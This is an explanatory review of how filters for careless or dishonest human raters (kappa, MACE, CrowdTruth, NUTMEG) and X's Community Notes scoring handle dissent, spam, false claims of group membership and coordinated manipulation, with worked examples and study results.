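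- the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between an item's mean label after filtering and its mean label among the non-spammers;
- the KL divergence, which compares the whole distribution of labels with that of the non-spammers.

### Accuracy peaks early

On DICES-350, kappa and MACE were most accurate when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of raters, which is two to five people. They still did better than removing nobody until about 10% of raters were removed. CrowdTruth and random removal soon did worse than removing nobody. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no method was ever more accurate than leaving everyone in.

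A developer who removes nobody from DICES-350 correctly classifies 104 of the 123 raters, an accuracy of 85%. Removing a spammer raises accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing an honest rater lowers it by the same amount. So once accuracy begins to fall, most of the raters the filter then removes are honest. On the survey, every method had removed at least as many honest raters as spammers at every stage.

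The labels also lost variety. CrowdTruth reduced entropy faster than MACE and kappa did. It also lowered the standard deviation on both datasets, while MACE and kappa lowered it only on the survey. A loss of variety isn't always bad, because removing people who answer at random should have the same effect. Comparing the remaining labels with those of the non-spammers is therefore more informative. On the survey, the mean absolute error changed little while the filters removed fewer than 5% of raters, and then it grew. On DICES-350, it grew much faster under CrowdTruth than under the other methods. The KL divergence results were less clear, eventually rising on the survey but fluctuating on DICES-350.

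Fleisig and colleagues conclude that developers should remove fewer than 5% of raters by these methods. Past that point, every method they tested moved the average labels away from those of the non-spammers. Following this advice leaves most of the spam in place. Even if all five raters in the bottom 4% of DICES-350 were spammers, 14 of the dataset's 19 spammers would remain.

### Real spammers are less random than honest raters

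To see what the filters were missing, Fleisig and colleagues measured the entropy of each rater's own answers across all the items, which is 0 for someone who never varies her answer. Most spammers were indistinguishable from honest raters on this measure and on their MACE and CrowdTruth scores. The ones who did stand out, most clearly on DICES-350, had unusually low entropy. They were less random than the honest raters. (The abstract on the publisher's page for Fleisig and colleagues puts one comparison backwards, and has the filters expecting spammers to be less random than they are. The latest version says more random, which is what the results show.)

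A spammer's answers can therefore vary less than a conscientious rater's, contrary to the usual picture of spammers as a source of noise. When the items really divide people, a conscientious rater's answers vary with the items, while a person in a hurry can click "safe" every time. In DICES-350, just over 60% of the labels from raters who passed the quality check were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". A person who always clicked "safe" would match those labels about 60% of the time, while two people who independently chose answers in those proportions would match each other only 47% of the time. The constant clicker thus starts with an advantage, although honest raters match each other more often than that 47% because they respond to the same conversations.

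Fleisig and colleagues confirmed the weakness by adding artificial spammers to the data. When the spammers answered at random, all three methods detected them fairly well, and accuracy peaked when the number of raters removed equalled the number of spammers. When the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, filtering with CrowdTruth or kappa was worse than removing nobody.

MACE found the artificial fixed spammers perfectly on DICES-350 but failed on the survey, probably because the same answer was the most common one for most of the survey questions. Anyone who always gave that answer matched nearly all of the answers that MACE inferred, and so looked highly competent. The same would happen in the ten-rater example if the developer dropped the two replies with swearing. The majority label would then be "harmless" on all eight remaining replies, and the spammer's labels would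 be identical to those of the ordinary raters, so no filter that uses only labels could tell them apart.

Kappa's failure is harder to explain. A rater who gives every item the same answer has a kappa of 0 with anyone whose answers vary, which should put that rater near the bottom of the ranking unless honest raters barely agree with one another. But when two raters both give the same answer to every item, kappa is 0 divided by 0. Adding many identical spammers creates many such pairs, so the result may depend on how the software scores them. On the real spammers in DICES-350, kappa did about as well as MACE.

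Agreement-based filters remove random spam, which exaggerates disagreement, more reliably than fixed spam, which usually hides it. If a filter keeps fixed spammers and removes honest dissenters, both mistakes make the raters seem to agree more than they do. Suppose 100 raters judge a reply. Ten are spammers who always say "harmless", 75 are honest raters who call it harmless, and 15 are honest raters who call it harmful. Among the honest raters, the rate of dissent is 15 in 90, or 17%. If a filter removes ten of the dissenters and no one else, the recorded rate falls to 5 in 90, or 6%.

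### How reliable are the spammer labels?

These are only two datasets, and neither resembles the pairwise comparisons used in RLHF. The survey is an especially hard case for MACE because people's feelings about their own working conditions have no true answer for the model to infer.

Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that the spammer labels are also judgments. If Aroyo and colleagues wrongly kept a careless rater, a filter that correctly removed him would have that removal counted as an error, which would lower its accuracy score. Any such mistake would also affect the mean absolute error, which is measured against the non-spammers' labels.

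The low-entropy finding has a further problem in DICES-350. Aroyo and colleagues identified bad raters partly by whether they gave every conversation the same label, so some of the marked spammers were bound to have low entropy. The survey avoids this circularity because the researchers judged people by their written answers, but its low-entropy spammers stood out less. The finding that most spammers look like everyone else isn't weakened by this problem, because the criterion should, if anything, have made the DICES-350 spammers easier to recognise from their labels.

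The manual check on DICES-350 also changed the demographic mix of the rater pool. Aroyo and colleagues' counts before and after the check imply that it removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, and 6 of 29 Black raters but none of 22 Latine raters. These numbers are small, and the removed raters may all have been careless, but Aroyo and colleagues say that separating sincere disagreement from noise needs more work.

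Their dataset also gives a reason to doubt the majority as a standard. A trust and safety expert also labelled every conversation, and a panel of five other experts checked the labels. In 30% of conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" and the raters' majority label was "safe". The reverse happened in only 4%. A rater who sided with the experts on every disputed conversation would have disagreed with the majority on about a third of the dataset, and an agreement-based filter would have counted that against her. The experts' view of safety isn't necessarily right either, but their labels are hard to dismiss as careless.

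### The case for these filters

Agreement-based filters have worked well on the tasks they were designed for. Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks with expert answers, such as deciding which of two events came first. Its competence scores correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with the share of items each rater got right. Average kappa correlated at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13. Kappa did worst on a task where nearly everyone chose the same few correct labels, because it scores raters too low when one answer dominates. Safety data in which most replies are harmless could cause the same problem.

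MACE also wasn't designed to be used as Fleisig and colleagues used it. It normally keeps every rater and gives more weight to the competent ones. This helps when estimating one correct answer per item, but it wouldn't necessarily help a minority. If a developer weighted a spread of labels by competence, the sharp dissenter's labels in the example would count for nothing, just as if the developer had removed her.

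Some evidence supports using CrowdTruth on subjective tasks. Balayn and Bozzon (2019), in *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference*, applied it to a public dataset in which about 3,500 people had rated the toxicity of 100,000 Wikipedia comments, with ten labels per comment. They checked by hand the labels of 60 people with very low or very high scores. The low scorers had labelled at random, while the high scorers' labels were mostly valid. When the ratings were reduced to toxic or not toxic, CrowdTruth's scores typically differed from Balayn and Bozzon's own scores by only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

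Plenty of disagreement remained after the spammers were removed. Only 10.5% of the remaining raters always agreed with the majority, and 51% disagreed with it about 15% of the time. Balayn and Bozzon found that CrowdTruth couldn't distinguish raters who made occasional mistakes from raters with valid minority judgments. But this problem affected only 2.33% of the raters, and removing them as well didn't change the pattern of disagreement, so the researchers considered the method satisfactory for the time being.

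This is the best evidence for using CrowdTruth where opinions differ, but it is weaker than it looks. The dataset's makers had already screened people with test questions and consistency checks, which may have removed many fixed spammers. Balayn and Bozzon checked people at the two ends of the scale, where filtering is easiest, and decided for themselves which labels were valid. The method also worked much less well when they kept the original five-point scale, with a typical gap of more than 0.5 between the two sets of scores. A pattern of disagreement can also look unchanged even if the few people removed were the only ones with a particular view.

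Fleisig and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which CrowdTruth's measures identified spammers with 88% accuracy. Workers in that experiment looked for relations between medical terms in a sentence. The researchers had judged 20 of the 93 workers to be low quality, so a filter that removed nobody would have been 78% accurate. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) compares CrowdTruth with majority voting on four tasks, including medical relations and the interpretation of sounds. But it tests the quality of the combined labels, which a method can improve while misjudging individual raters.

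The results suggest that how well the filters work depends on the task and the kind of spam. Low agreement is a good sign of carelessness when most spammers click at random and the items have agreed answers, but a poor one when the items divide people and the spammers favour the most common answer. A developer can't tell from the agreement scores alone which situation she is in, because a low score can come from either carelessness or dissent.

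Losing honest raters is especially harmful when a developer wants to know which items are contested. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used a dataset with 100 labels per item to test how many a model needs. About ten labels per item gave most of the possible improvement in predicting the overall spread of answers. The model needed 20 to 50 to learn which items people disagreed about most, because measuring small minorities takes more raters. The task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli doesn't expect the exact numbers to hold elsewhere. But most datasets have only a few raters per item, so removing one dissenter can make a contested item look unanimous.

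Removing only the few lowest scorers limits this damage. To remove more spammers safely, Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding evidence other than the opinions themselves, such as raters' time spent or answers to control questions.

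## Models that give each group its own answer, and false claims of membership

Agreement-based filters give a dissenter a low score because they compare her with all the other raters. If she dissents because of what she knows as a member of a community, a developer could compare her with that community instead. *NUTMEG*, a 2025 paper by Jonathan Ivey, Susan Gauch and David Jurgens, presents a statistical model of the same name that infers a separate answer to each item for each group of raters and scores each rater against her own group's answers. To use it, the developer has to know which group each rater belongs to, and often the only evidence is what raters say about themselves.

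### How NUTMEG works

NUTMEG modifies MACE, a spam-finding model that assumes each item has one true answer, by allowing one true answer per group. As in MACE, each rater has a competence, which is the probability that she is trying, and a spamming distribution, from which she picks a label when she isn't. When she is trying, she gives her own group's answer.

The developer sees only the labels and the groups. The fitting procedure, variational Bayes, searches for the competences and spamming distributions that make the observed labels most probable, and estimates the groups' answers in the process. It initially assumes that every answer is equally likely and that most raters try either almost always or almost never.

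For example, two members of a community might label the same reply, one with a competence of 0.9 who says "harmful" and one with a competence of 0.2 who says "harmless". Both flip a coin when they aren't trying, so the first gives the community's answer 95% of the time and the second 60%. The probability of seeing these two labels is 0.95 × 0.4, or 0.38, if the community's true answer is "harmful", and 0.05 × 0.6, or 0.03, if it is "harmless". NUTMEG therefore puts the chance that the community finds the reply harmful at 0.38/0.41, or 93%, whereas a simple vote would be a tie.

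The same reasoning raises the competence of the dissenter in the earlier example of ten raters. Eight ordinary raters called only the two replies with swearing harmful, the dissenter called only the three replies with a stereotype about her community harmful, and a spammer clicked "harmless" every time. If two more members of her community join and label exactly as she does, and the spammer belongs to the community too, MACE still gives her a competence of 0 because the eight ordinary raters outnumber the rest. NUTMEG infers that the community finds the three stereotypes harmful and the swearing harmless. This explains all the labels from the dissenter and the two new members, so their competence is 1. The spammer's competence is still 0 because "always harmless" explains all his labels.

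In NUTMEG, a rater's labels depend only on her own group's answers, so fitting it is equivalent to running MACE on each group separately. Labels from other groups therefore don't help identify the spammers in a small group. If a group has only one rater, we can't tell from her labels whether she is giving the group's view or clicking at random.

The groups do affect one another when nobody from a group has labelled an item. NUTMEG then averages the missing group's answers to other items on which the remaining groups gave the same answers. If the community agreed with the majority on 80% of the replies that the majority called harmless, NUTMEG estimates an 80% chance that it would agree on this one. The estimate doesn't depend on what the reply says, so it can't identify which replies the community would object to.

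### Results on simulated raters

Ivey and colleagues first tested the model on simulated raters, whose true opinions they knew. They created 150 raters, about 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items, each with two possible labels. Each item received five labels, so a rater labelled about 17 items on average. They varied how often the two groups disagreed, from never to always, and raised the share of random labels from 0 to 25%.

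In a comparison, NUTMEG, majority voting, the Dawid–Skene model, MACE and two related models all recovered the majority's answers well. As the groups disagreed more often, the other five methods got more of the minority's answers wrong, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. NUTMEG's accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22% as spam rose from zero to 25%.

NUTMEG also identified careless raters better than MACE did. Its competence estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE's.

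These simulations suit NUTMEG because the raters behaved exactly as it assumes. Those who tried always gave their group's answer, and the rest answered at random. Real spammers often repeat one answer instead, and members of real communities disagree with each other.

Even so, NUTMEG overestimated how often the groups disagreed when they rarely did, and underestimated it when they nearly always did. More spam made both errors worse. A developer who wants to know whether a small group has any distinctive views is therefore likely to get too high an estimate of how often it disagrees with other groups.

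### How many raters a small group needs

In a second simulation, Ivey and colleagues fixed spam at 10% and had the groups disagree on 20% of items. They varied the size of the minority and the number of labels per item. The table gives the share of the minority's answers that NUTMEG got right.

| Labels per item | Minority is 10% of raters | Minority is 20% | Minority is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% |
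| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% |
| 7 | 79% | 90% | 96% |
| 9 | 82% | 93% | 99% |
| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% |

These figures are weaker than they look because the two groups agreed on 80% of items. A developer who assumed that the minority shared the majority's view would therefore have been right about 80% of the time. For a minority of one in ten, NUTMEG did worse than this with three, five or seven labels per item, and only slightly better with nine. Many datasets used to train chatbots have three to five labels per item.

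The cause is a shortage of minority raters. If five raters are drawn at random from a pool that is 10% minority, 59% of items get no minority rater, and only 8% get two or more. When an item has only one minority rater, there is no second opinion from her group.

Ivey and colleagues recommend ensuring that each group labels enough items, instead of collecting more labels overall. Developers can also decline to estimate a group's answer when too few of its members have labelled the item.

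### Results on real ratings

To test on real people's ratings, Ivey and colleagues used POPQUORN, a dataset of politeness and offensiveness ratings that also records raters' age, gender, race and education. They reduced the five-point ratings to yes or no and trained text classifiers on four versions of the data: every rater's own labels, majority labels, MACE's labels, and NUTMEG's labels for each group. They measured how closely each classifier predicted the spread of labels from new raters in each group.

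The classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels did significantly better than all the others on politeness when the researchers grouped raters by age, gender or education, but not when they grouped them by race. The four versions did not differ significantly on offensiveness.

The politeness result is good evidence that removing noise within groups can help. The new raters' labels still contained whatever spam those raters produced, which should, if anything, have favoured training on every label. But the researchers left out groups that supplied 5% of the labels or fewer, because they had too little data on them. The test therefore excluded the smallest minorities, whose views are the most likely to disappear under majority labelling.

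### Dissent within a group

Ivey and colleagues suggest that the offensiveness result arose because the disagreement didn't follow demographic lines. One comment used a swear word to call somebody a legend, and whether that is offensive depends on how a person feels about swearing. Another comment could have been either sincere or sarcastic. A person's age or education would be a poor predictor of how they read either comment.

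Raters' traits also explained very little of the variation in the PluriHarms ratings. *NUTMEG* cites some studies that found demographics explain a lot of the disagreement and others that found they explain very little. It concludes that the model is most useful where there is already reason to think the groups differ.

Dividing raters into groups unrelated to their opinions doesn't protect dissenters. If a developer grouped raters by month of birth, each group would contain roughly the same mix of opinions as the whole pool, so a dissenter would still be outnumbered. Each group would also have only about a twelfth of the labels.

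Members of a relevant group can still disagree with each other. Suppose the milder dissenter, who finds both the stereotypes and the swearing harmful, also belongs to the community. Her competence under MACE was 0.63. NUTMEG compares her with her community, but she disagrees with it on the two replies with swearing, so her competence rises only to 0.71, ignoring the initial assumptions about competence. She read every reply and agrees with each side about what that side finds harmful, yet NUTMEG's estimate implies that she wasn't trying on 29% of the items.

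Narrower groups might have fewer internal disagreements, but they would also have fewer raters. Two genders, five age bands and five racial groups make 50 combinations, so 150 raters would average three per combination. Ivey and colleagues avoided this by analysing age, gender, race and education separately. Each rater therefore has four estimates of her competence, one for each grouping, and these may differ.

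### Why small groups attract impostors

NUTMEG takes each rater's group membership as given. But people can tick the wrong box by mistake, or lie to get paid work, and even a low rate of false claims can swamp a small group. If p is the share of people who belong to the group, f is the share of outsiders who claim to, and all real members say so, then

share of impostors = (1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

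If a group makes up 2% of the population and 3% of everyone else falsely claims to belong to it, about 60% of the people claiming membership are impostors. At the same rate of false claims, the share of impostors is about 11% for a group that makes up 20% of the population and about 3% for one that makes up half.

How much false claims of membership affect NUTMEG depends on how the impostors label. Suppose 100 people claim to belong to a community that finds a certain reply harmful, but 60 of them are outsiders. If the outsiders flip coins, about 70 of the 100 labels will be "harmful", and NUTMEG will probably infer the right answer and rate the outsiders as unreliable, since they agree with nobody consistently. If the outsiders read the reply and honestly call it harmless, NUTMEG will infer that the community finds it harmless and rate the 40 real members as less reliable for disagreeing.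 Impostors who label carefully therefore do more damage than those who label at random, and they would pass any attention check.

Developers who want to hear from rare groups give outsiders a reason to claim membership falsely. They often need to offer extra pay to find enough members, and outsiders who might want the money outnumber members of a 2% group by 49 to 1. Giving the group's labels extra weight also tempts people who want to steer the model. If two groups count equally and one has 980 raters while the other has 20, a label in the small group has 49 times the influence of a label in the large one. A strategic rater could therefore gain more by lying about her group than by exaggerating any of her ratings.

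Opening several accounts has the same effect as recruiting other impostors. In a pool of 1,000 raters, a person with six accounts controls 0.6% of the votes, which hardly matters. But if those accounts all claim to belong to a community with five real raters, they become the majority. Since the six accounts always agree, NUTMEG would also rate them as highly competent.

### How often people claim to be someone they aren't

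The evidence comes from survey research, where people must meet certain criteria to take part and be paid. *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) reports four studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) in which a substantial number of participants misrepresented details such as their demographics or the products they owned. Some did so because the study openly stated whom it wanted. Others worked this out after an earlier exclusion from the study or from their experience of similar ones. Most answers to screening questions can be honest while most participants are impostors, as the paper's title describes and as the formula predicts for rare groups.

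Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017), in *Character Misrepresentation by Amazon Turk Workers*, studied the same behaviour in marketing research. They identified 24% to 83% of respondents across their studies as probable impostors, according to *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* (2022).

The problem also occurs outside MTurk. For *Fraud in Online Surveys*, Bell and Gift (2023) hired a well-known market research firm to find members of a specific population, then tested the respondents with rigorous screening questions. Over 81% seemed to have misrepresented their credentials to get into the survey, and the rates were similarly high among the suppliers the firm used.

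These percentages describe the people who got in. To predict what would happen with another group, a developer needs to know how many outsiders lie when they have the chance. The best estimate comes from Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues' 2019 experiment, *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility*. They invited a nationally representative sample of American adults to a one-minute paid survey about vaccines, and 2,275 responded. People found out who was eligible only after clicking the link.

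In the control group, where payment didn't depend on vaccination, 52.2% of people said they had received a flu vaccine in the past six months. This rose to between 62% and 63% when only vaccinated people could take part and be paid, and fell to between 42% and 47% when only unvaccinated people could. The researchers had assigned people to these conditions at random, so the true rate should have been about the same in each. They estimated that between 10.5% and 22.8% of ineligible people had lied.

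People may be less willing to invent a disability or an ethnic background than to tell a small lie about a flu vaccine. But if outsiders claimed to belong to a 2% group at these rates, between 84% and 92% of the claimed members would be impostors, which is close to what Bell and Gift found.

Fernandez Lynch and colleagues also checked whether the lying had distorted answers to the rest of the survey. They found no significant difference in attitudes to vaccines between people who had a reason to lie about their vaccination and people who didn't. This is weak reassurance, because even if the liars had answered exactly as unvaccinated people do, the average would have moved by only about 0.05 points, which the study could hardly have detected. The shift would have been so small because only about one in six of those who claimed to be vaccinated in order to be paid was lying, and the attitudes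 of vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the control group differed by only 0.29 points on a five-point scale.

More recent work suggests that some groups attract more false claims than others. In *Comparing Health Survey Data Cost and Quality Between Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Ipsos' KnowledgePanel* (2024), 14.4% of 6,750 MTurk respondents said they had a made-up health condition, compared with 0.5% of 4,134 people on KnowledgePanel, which recruits its members by random sampling. Removing these respondents reduced the number who identified as Hispanic. This fits Pew Research Center's finding that bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be Hispanic.

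Researchers know less about how common multiple accounts are. Lawlor and colleagues (2021) write in *Suspicious and fraudulent online survey participation* that people who enter paid surveys fraudulently often do so several times. *Data Integrity Issues With Web-Based Studies* (2024) describes a study of self-harm among autistic and non-autistic adults that offered a £10 voucher. Some people who signed up asked mainly about payment, could not describe their own experiences when the researchers probed, and tried to register more than once. NORC's *Using nonprobability survey samples can be dangerous gamble* cites a case in which only three of 981 responses were real. NORC runs its own survey panel recruited by random sampling, so it has an interest in the failures of nonprobability samples.

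### Would lower pay help?

Paying less would probably not reduce lying much. Fernandez Lynch and colleagues offered different people $5, $10 or $20 and found no sign that more money led to more lying. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* (2026) concludes that it is still uncertain whether smaller payments would reduce deception. The experiment compared only amounts that are generous for a minute's work, so a payment of a few cents might have given a different result.

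Paying nothing would remove the financial motive, but it would also mean losing most of the participants. *Digital Deception* (2026) reports a comparison of three rewards for a survey advertised on social media. A $15 reward brought in 142 completed surveys in 17 hours, and a $5 reward brought in 148 in 39 hours. With no reward, the researchers had 24 after 60 hours and had spent four times as much on advertising as for the $15 reward.

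### Hiding what the developer is looking for

A more promising approach is to keep raters from knowing which answer gets them the work. Hydock (2017) tested this on MTurk in *Assessing and overcoming participant dishonesty in online data collection*. One version of a survey openly asked for women only and paid 50 cents. The other began with a separate questionnaire of 12 background questions in random order, which paid raters 10 cents whatever they answered, and then invited only those who said they were women to the main survey.

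Hydock checked the participants against records of about 45,000 people who had taken earlier surveys. With the open request, 31 of the 240 women found in the records (12.9%) had previously said they were men, compared with 4 of 208 (1.9%) with the hidden criterion. In a second experiment, the criterion was being over 35. With the open request, 13 of 124 participants (10.5%) had earlier given an age that made them too young, compared with none of 138 with the hidden criterion.

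Some of these people were careless rather than dishonest. Nine participants in the women-only survey said at the end that they were men, which a deliberate impostor would be unlikely to do. Even without these nine, the open request let in significantly more impostors than the hidden criterion. The gap is large, but differences between the participants may account for part of it, because Hydock ran the two versions one after the other instead of assigning people at random.

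Women and people over 35 are also easy to find. A developer would have to screen about 50 people to find one member of a 2% group, which at 10 cents each adds $5 to the cost of every rater. Honest mistakes would also matter more for a small group. In Hydock's records, about 1% of the answers about age or gender contradicted the same person's first answer. If 1% of outsiders ticked the box for a 2% group by accident, about a third of its claimed members would not belong to it. Asking again some weeks later would catch most of these mistakes, but not a lie that the rater remembers.

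Hidden criteria also become easier to guess the more they are used. Chandler and Paolacci's participants had inferred them from previous studies, and a rater who has done a dozen tasks about disability, for example, will know what the next questionnaire is for. Wessling and colleagues instead propose a standing panel, whose managers keep collecting information about members and remove those who misrepresent themselves. The developer can then choose raters using answers they gave before they had a reason to lie.

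Better recruitment alone does not prevent false claims of membership. Fernandez Lynch and colleagues recruited from KnowledgePanel, the same panel on which hardly anyone claimed to have the made-up illness. Many participants still lied when the survey stated which answer would get them paid.

A developer can also compare the share of raters who claim to belong to a group with the group's known share of the population. If 5% of raters claim membership of a group that makes up 2% of the population, up to 60% of those claims may be false. But the developer can't tell from this which claims are false, and the group may be more common among online workers than in the general population.

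### When the checks remove real members

Checks for impostors can exclude real members of a minority, much as agreement-based filters exclude honest dissenters. Hydock's method would count a transgender woman as an impostor if her answer about gender had changed since an earlier survey. A person with a recent diagnosis would fail a similar consistency check on health. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a literature review, warns that overly strict exclusion can distort the findings and that suspicious cases sometimes add to a sample's diversity.

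Asking annotators for documents would settle some cases, but developers would have to store sensitive personal data, and members of many relevant groups, such as those defined by faith or political outlook, have no documents to show. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that *NUTMEG* could increase the collection of personal data, and they consider the benefit worth the risk. The model would also accept groups inferred from how people label, so annotators would not have to declare membership, but Ivey and colleagues did not test this.

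## Inferring viewpoints from the ratings themselves: the case of Community Notes

A developer who doesn't want to rely on what raters say about themselves can infer their viewpoints from how they rate. The best-known example is Community Notes, which the social media company X uses to add context to misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes on a post, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Raters choose which notes to rate and often have a political stake in the result, so strategic misreporting is a more obvious risk here than in paid labelling.

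### Separating helpfulness from viewpoint

*Birdwatch* (2022), the designers' original paper, predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as

r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average level of all ratings, i_u is the rater's leniency and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The rater's viewpoint f_u and the note's viewpoint f_n are each a single number, positive or negative. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

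X's software starts with only the ratings, r, and searches for the values that minimise the following sum over all of them:

(r − r̂)² + λ_i(μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + λ_f(f_u² + f_n²)

The first term is the prediction error, and the others are penalties that keep the values close to zero. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives their strengths as λ_i = 0.15 and λ_f = 0.03. Because the penalty on viewpoints, λ_f, is one fifth of λ_i, the software attributes as much approval as possible to shared viewpoint, and a note's helpfulness score reflects the rest. Raters with similar rating records end up with similar viewpoints. As Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gaming Consensus*, the viewpoint scale typically corresponds to political orientation, although the software receives no information about politics.

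A note needs a helpfulness score of about 0.40 to become public. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that the note's viewpoint must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5. X labels a note "not helpful" if its score falls below a cut-off, which different studies give as −0.05 or −0.08. All other notes stay hidden under the label "needs more ratings". Of the 1.85 million notes in Selvam and colleagues' data, 7.9% were labelled helpful, 4.0% not helpful and 88.1% needs more ratings.

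### Two notes with equal approval

Suppose ten people rate each of two notes, and all twenty ratings are "helpful". The first note's raters all have a viewpoint of −0.5, while the second note's raters are split evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Let μ and every rater's leniency both be 0.17, close to the real averages. Together they explain 0.34 of each rating, so the note's helpfulness and viewpoint must account for the other 0.66.

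For the second note, viewpoint is no help, because any value that raised the prediction for one side would lower it for the other. The software therefore minimises (0.66 − i_n)² + 0.15 i_n², which gives a helpfulness of 0.66/1.15, or 0.57. For the first note, it minimises

(0.66 − i_n + 0.5 f_n)² + 0.15 i_n² + 0.03 f_n²

Now the cheaper viewpoint term can do much of the work, and helpfulness is only 0.28.

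| Ratings | Helpfulness | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ten helpful, all from one side | 0.28 | −0.69 |
| The same, plus one helpful from that side | 0.28 | −0.69 |
| The same ten, plus one helpful from the other side | 0.48 | −0.26 |
| The same ten, plus one not helpful from the other side | 0.20 | −0.84 |
| Five helpful from each side | 0.57 | 0 |

An eleventh approval lifts the note over the threshold if it comes from the other side, but does not change its score if it comes from the same side. In practice, one approval from the other side would not be enough, because X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. The example also holds the raters' values fixed and applies the penalties to every rating. In versions that instead use a fixed penalty for each note, such as the one in *Two Fault Lines* (2026), notes with few ratings score closer to zero.

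### The helpfulness filter

X scores raters as well as notes. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, each rater's score is

(s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of her valid ratings and s is the number that matched the note's final label. The penalty h counts the notes she called helpful that other raters overwhelmingly marked as harassment or abuse. If her score is below 0.66, X leaves her ratings out of a second round of scoring. A rater with 20 valid ratings and no penalties therefore needs 14 matches to stay in. A rating is valid only if she gave it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note received its label, so she can't improve her score by copying settled results.

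This scoring method penalizes dissenters less than an ordinary agreement score does. It excludes notes that still need more ratings, which include most of the notes that divide the two sides, so disagreeing about them doesn't lower an honest partisan's score. But a rater who rejects notes that both sides accept can still fall below the cut-off.

### A simulation with honest raters

Nobody knows how helpful real notes are, so Truong and colleagues ran X's open-source code on simulated notes. They gave each note a true helpfulness and viewpoint, and each rater a true leniency and viewpoint, then generated ratings from the equation with some randomness. This let them check whether the software published the notes that were helpful enough to publish. In a first test, 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes.

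| Error | What it measures | Rate in the first test |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Share of helpful notes that stay hidden | 1.3% |
| Pollution | Share of published notes that are unhelpful | 7.0% |
| Infiltration | Share of unhelpful notes that get published | 2.7% |
| Waste | Share of hidden notes that are helpful | 0.5% |

The main simulations had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, with the ratings distributed as unevenly as in the real data. Suppression was now usually above 40%, even with honest raters. Some of this suppression probably comes from the penalties, which lower the scores of notes with few ratings. Many of the errors were also small. When raters were honest and had no opposing camps, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than those that deserved publication.

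Honest differences made the errors worse. When raters varied widely in leniency, suppression rose above 80%. When the notes themselves fell into two opposed camps, almost 80% of published notes were unhelpful, though Truong and colleagues count a note as unhelpful if its true viewpoint is too one-sided, however useful it is. Polarisation among raters, however, reduced pollution. Both suppression and pollution rose when people mostly rated notes from their own side, and fell when they mostly rated notes from the other side.

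### Raters who mark down helpful notes

Truong and colleagues then made some raters dishonest. Without coordinating, these raters swapped "helpful" and "not helpful" on notes that deserved publication and rated other notes normally. When about 12% of raters did this every time, suppression and pollution both reached 100%, so no helpful note appeared and every published note was unhelpful.

The filter catches such raters only while the final labels are mostly right. Suppose a dishonest rater marks 30 notes "not helpful", of which 12 deserve the label "helpful" and 18 deserve "not helpful". If the labels are right, she matches 18 of 30, or 60%, and the filter removes her. But if she and others like her push six of the helpful notes down to "needs more ratings", those six no longer count, so she matches 18 of 24, or 75%, and stays in. If they push helpful notes down to "not helpful", she gains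 matches and honest raters lose them.

Truong and colleagues blame the filter for the breakdown, but their supplementary tests cast doubt on this, because the error rates were much the same with the filter switched off. Another possible cause, which they didn't test, is that the simulated raters had no opposing camps. The dishonest raters may therefore have created the clearest division in the data, and the software may have treated it as a difference of viewpoint.

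In these simulations, coordinated raters did more selective damage, marking down only helpful notes that leaned a certain way. The share of targeted notes suppressed began to rise when about 5% of raters took part and reached 100% at about 20%, while other notes were almost unaffected. When raters were polarised, or favoured notes from one side, as few as 5% acting together could suppress nine tenths of the helpful notes they targeted. Even when the filter caught many of the coordinated raters, most of the people it removed were honest.

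These percentages depend on assumptions that may not hold on X. The dishonest raters always recognised a helpful note, which real ones wouldn't always do. X's data included about 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be about 138,000 people. However, a campaign only needs to make up a large enough share of the people who rate the notes it targets.

### The designers' response

Four of the seven researchers behind *Gaming Consensus* work on Community Notes. The paper mentions Truong and colleagues' simulations as related work, but neither disputes nor explains the error rates. It also lists safeguards beyond the core equation. X looks for groups of raters whose ratings are suspiciously similar, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. The second safeguard seems worthwhile, since *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that removing the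 most active raters changed which notes X would display.

Selvam and colleagues also found that, because a rater's inferred viewpoint depends entirely on her past ratings, one person with several accounts could give them records that resemble opposing viewpoints, then approve the same note from all of them. In a test on a copy of the real ratings, up to 10.7% of recent notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings could reach the publication threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. The equation can't distinguish an invented viewpoint from a real one, although inventing one takes more work than falsely claiming to belong to a group.

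In response, X now recalculates each note's score using only ratings it requested. If this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings, the note stays hidden. An attacker can't choose which notes X will ask about. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X asked 1% of raters about each note, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts.

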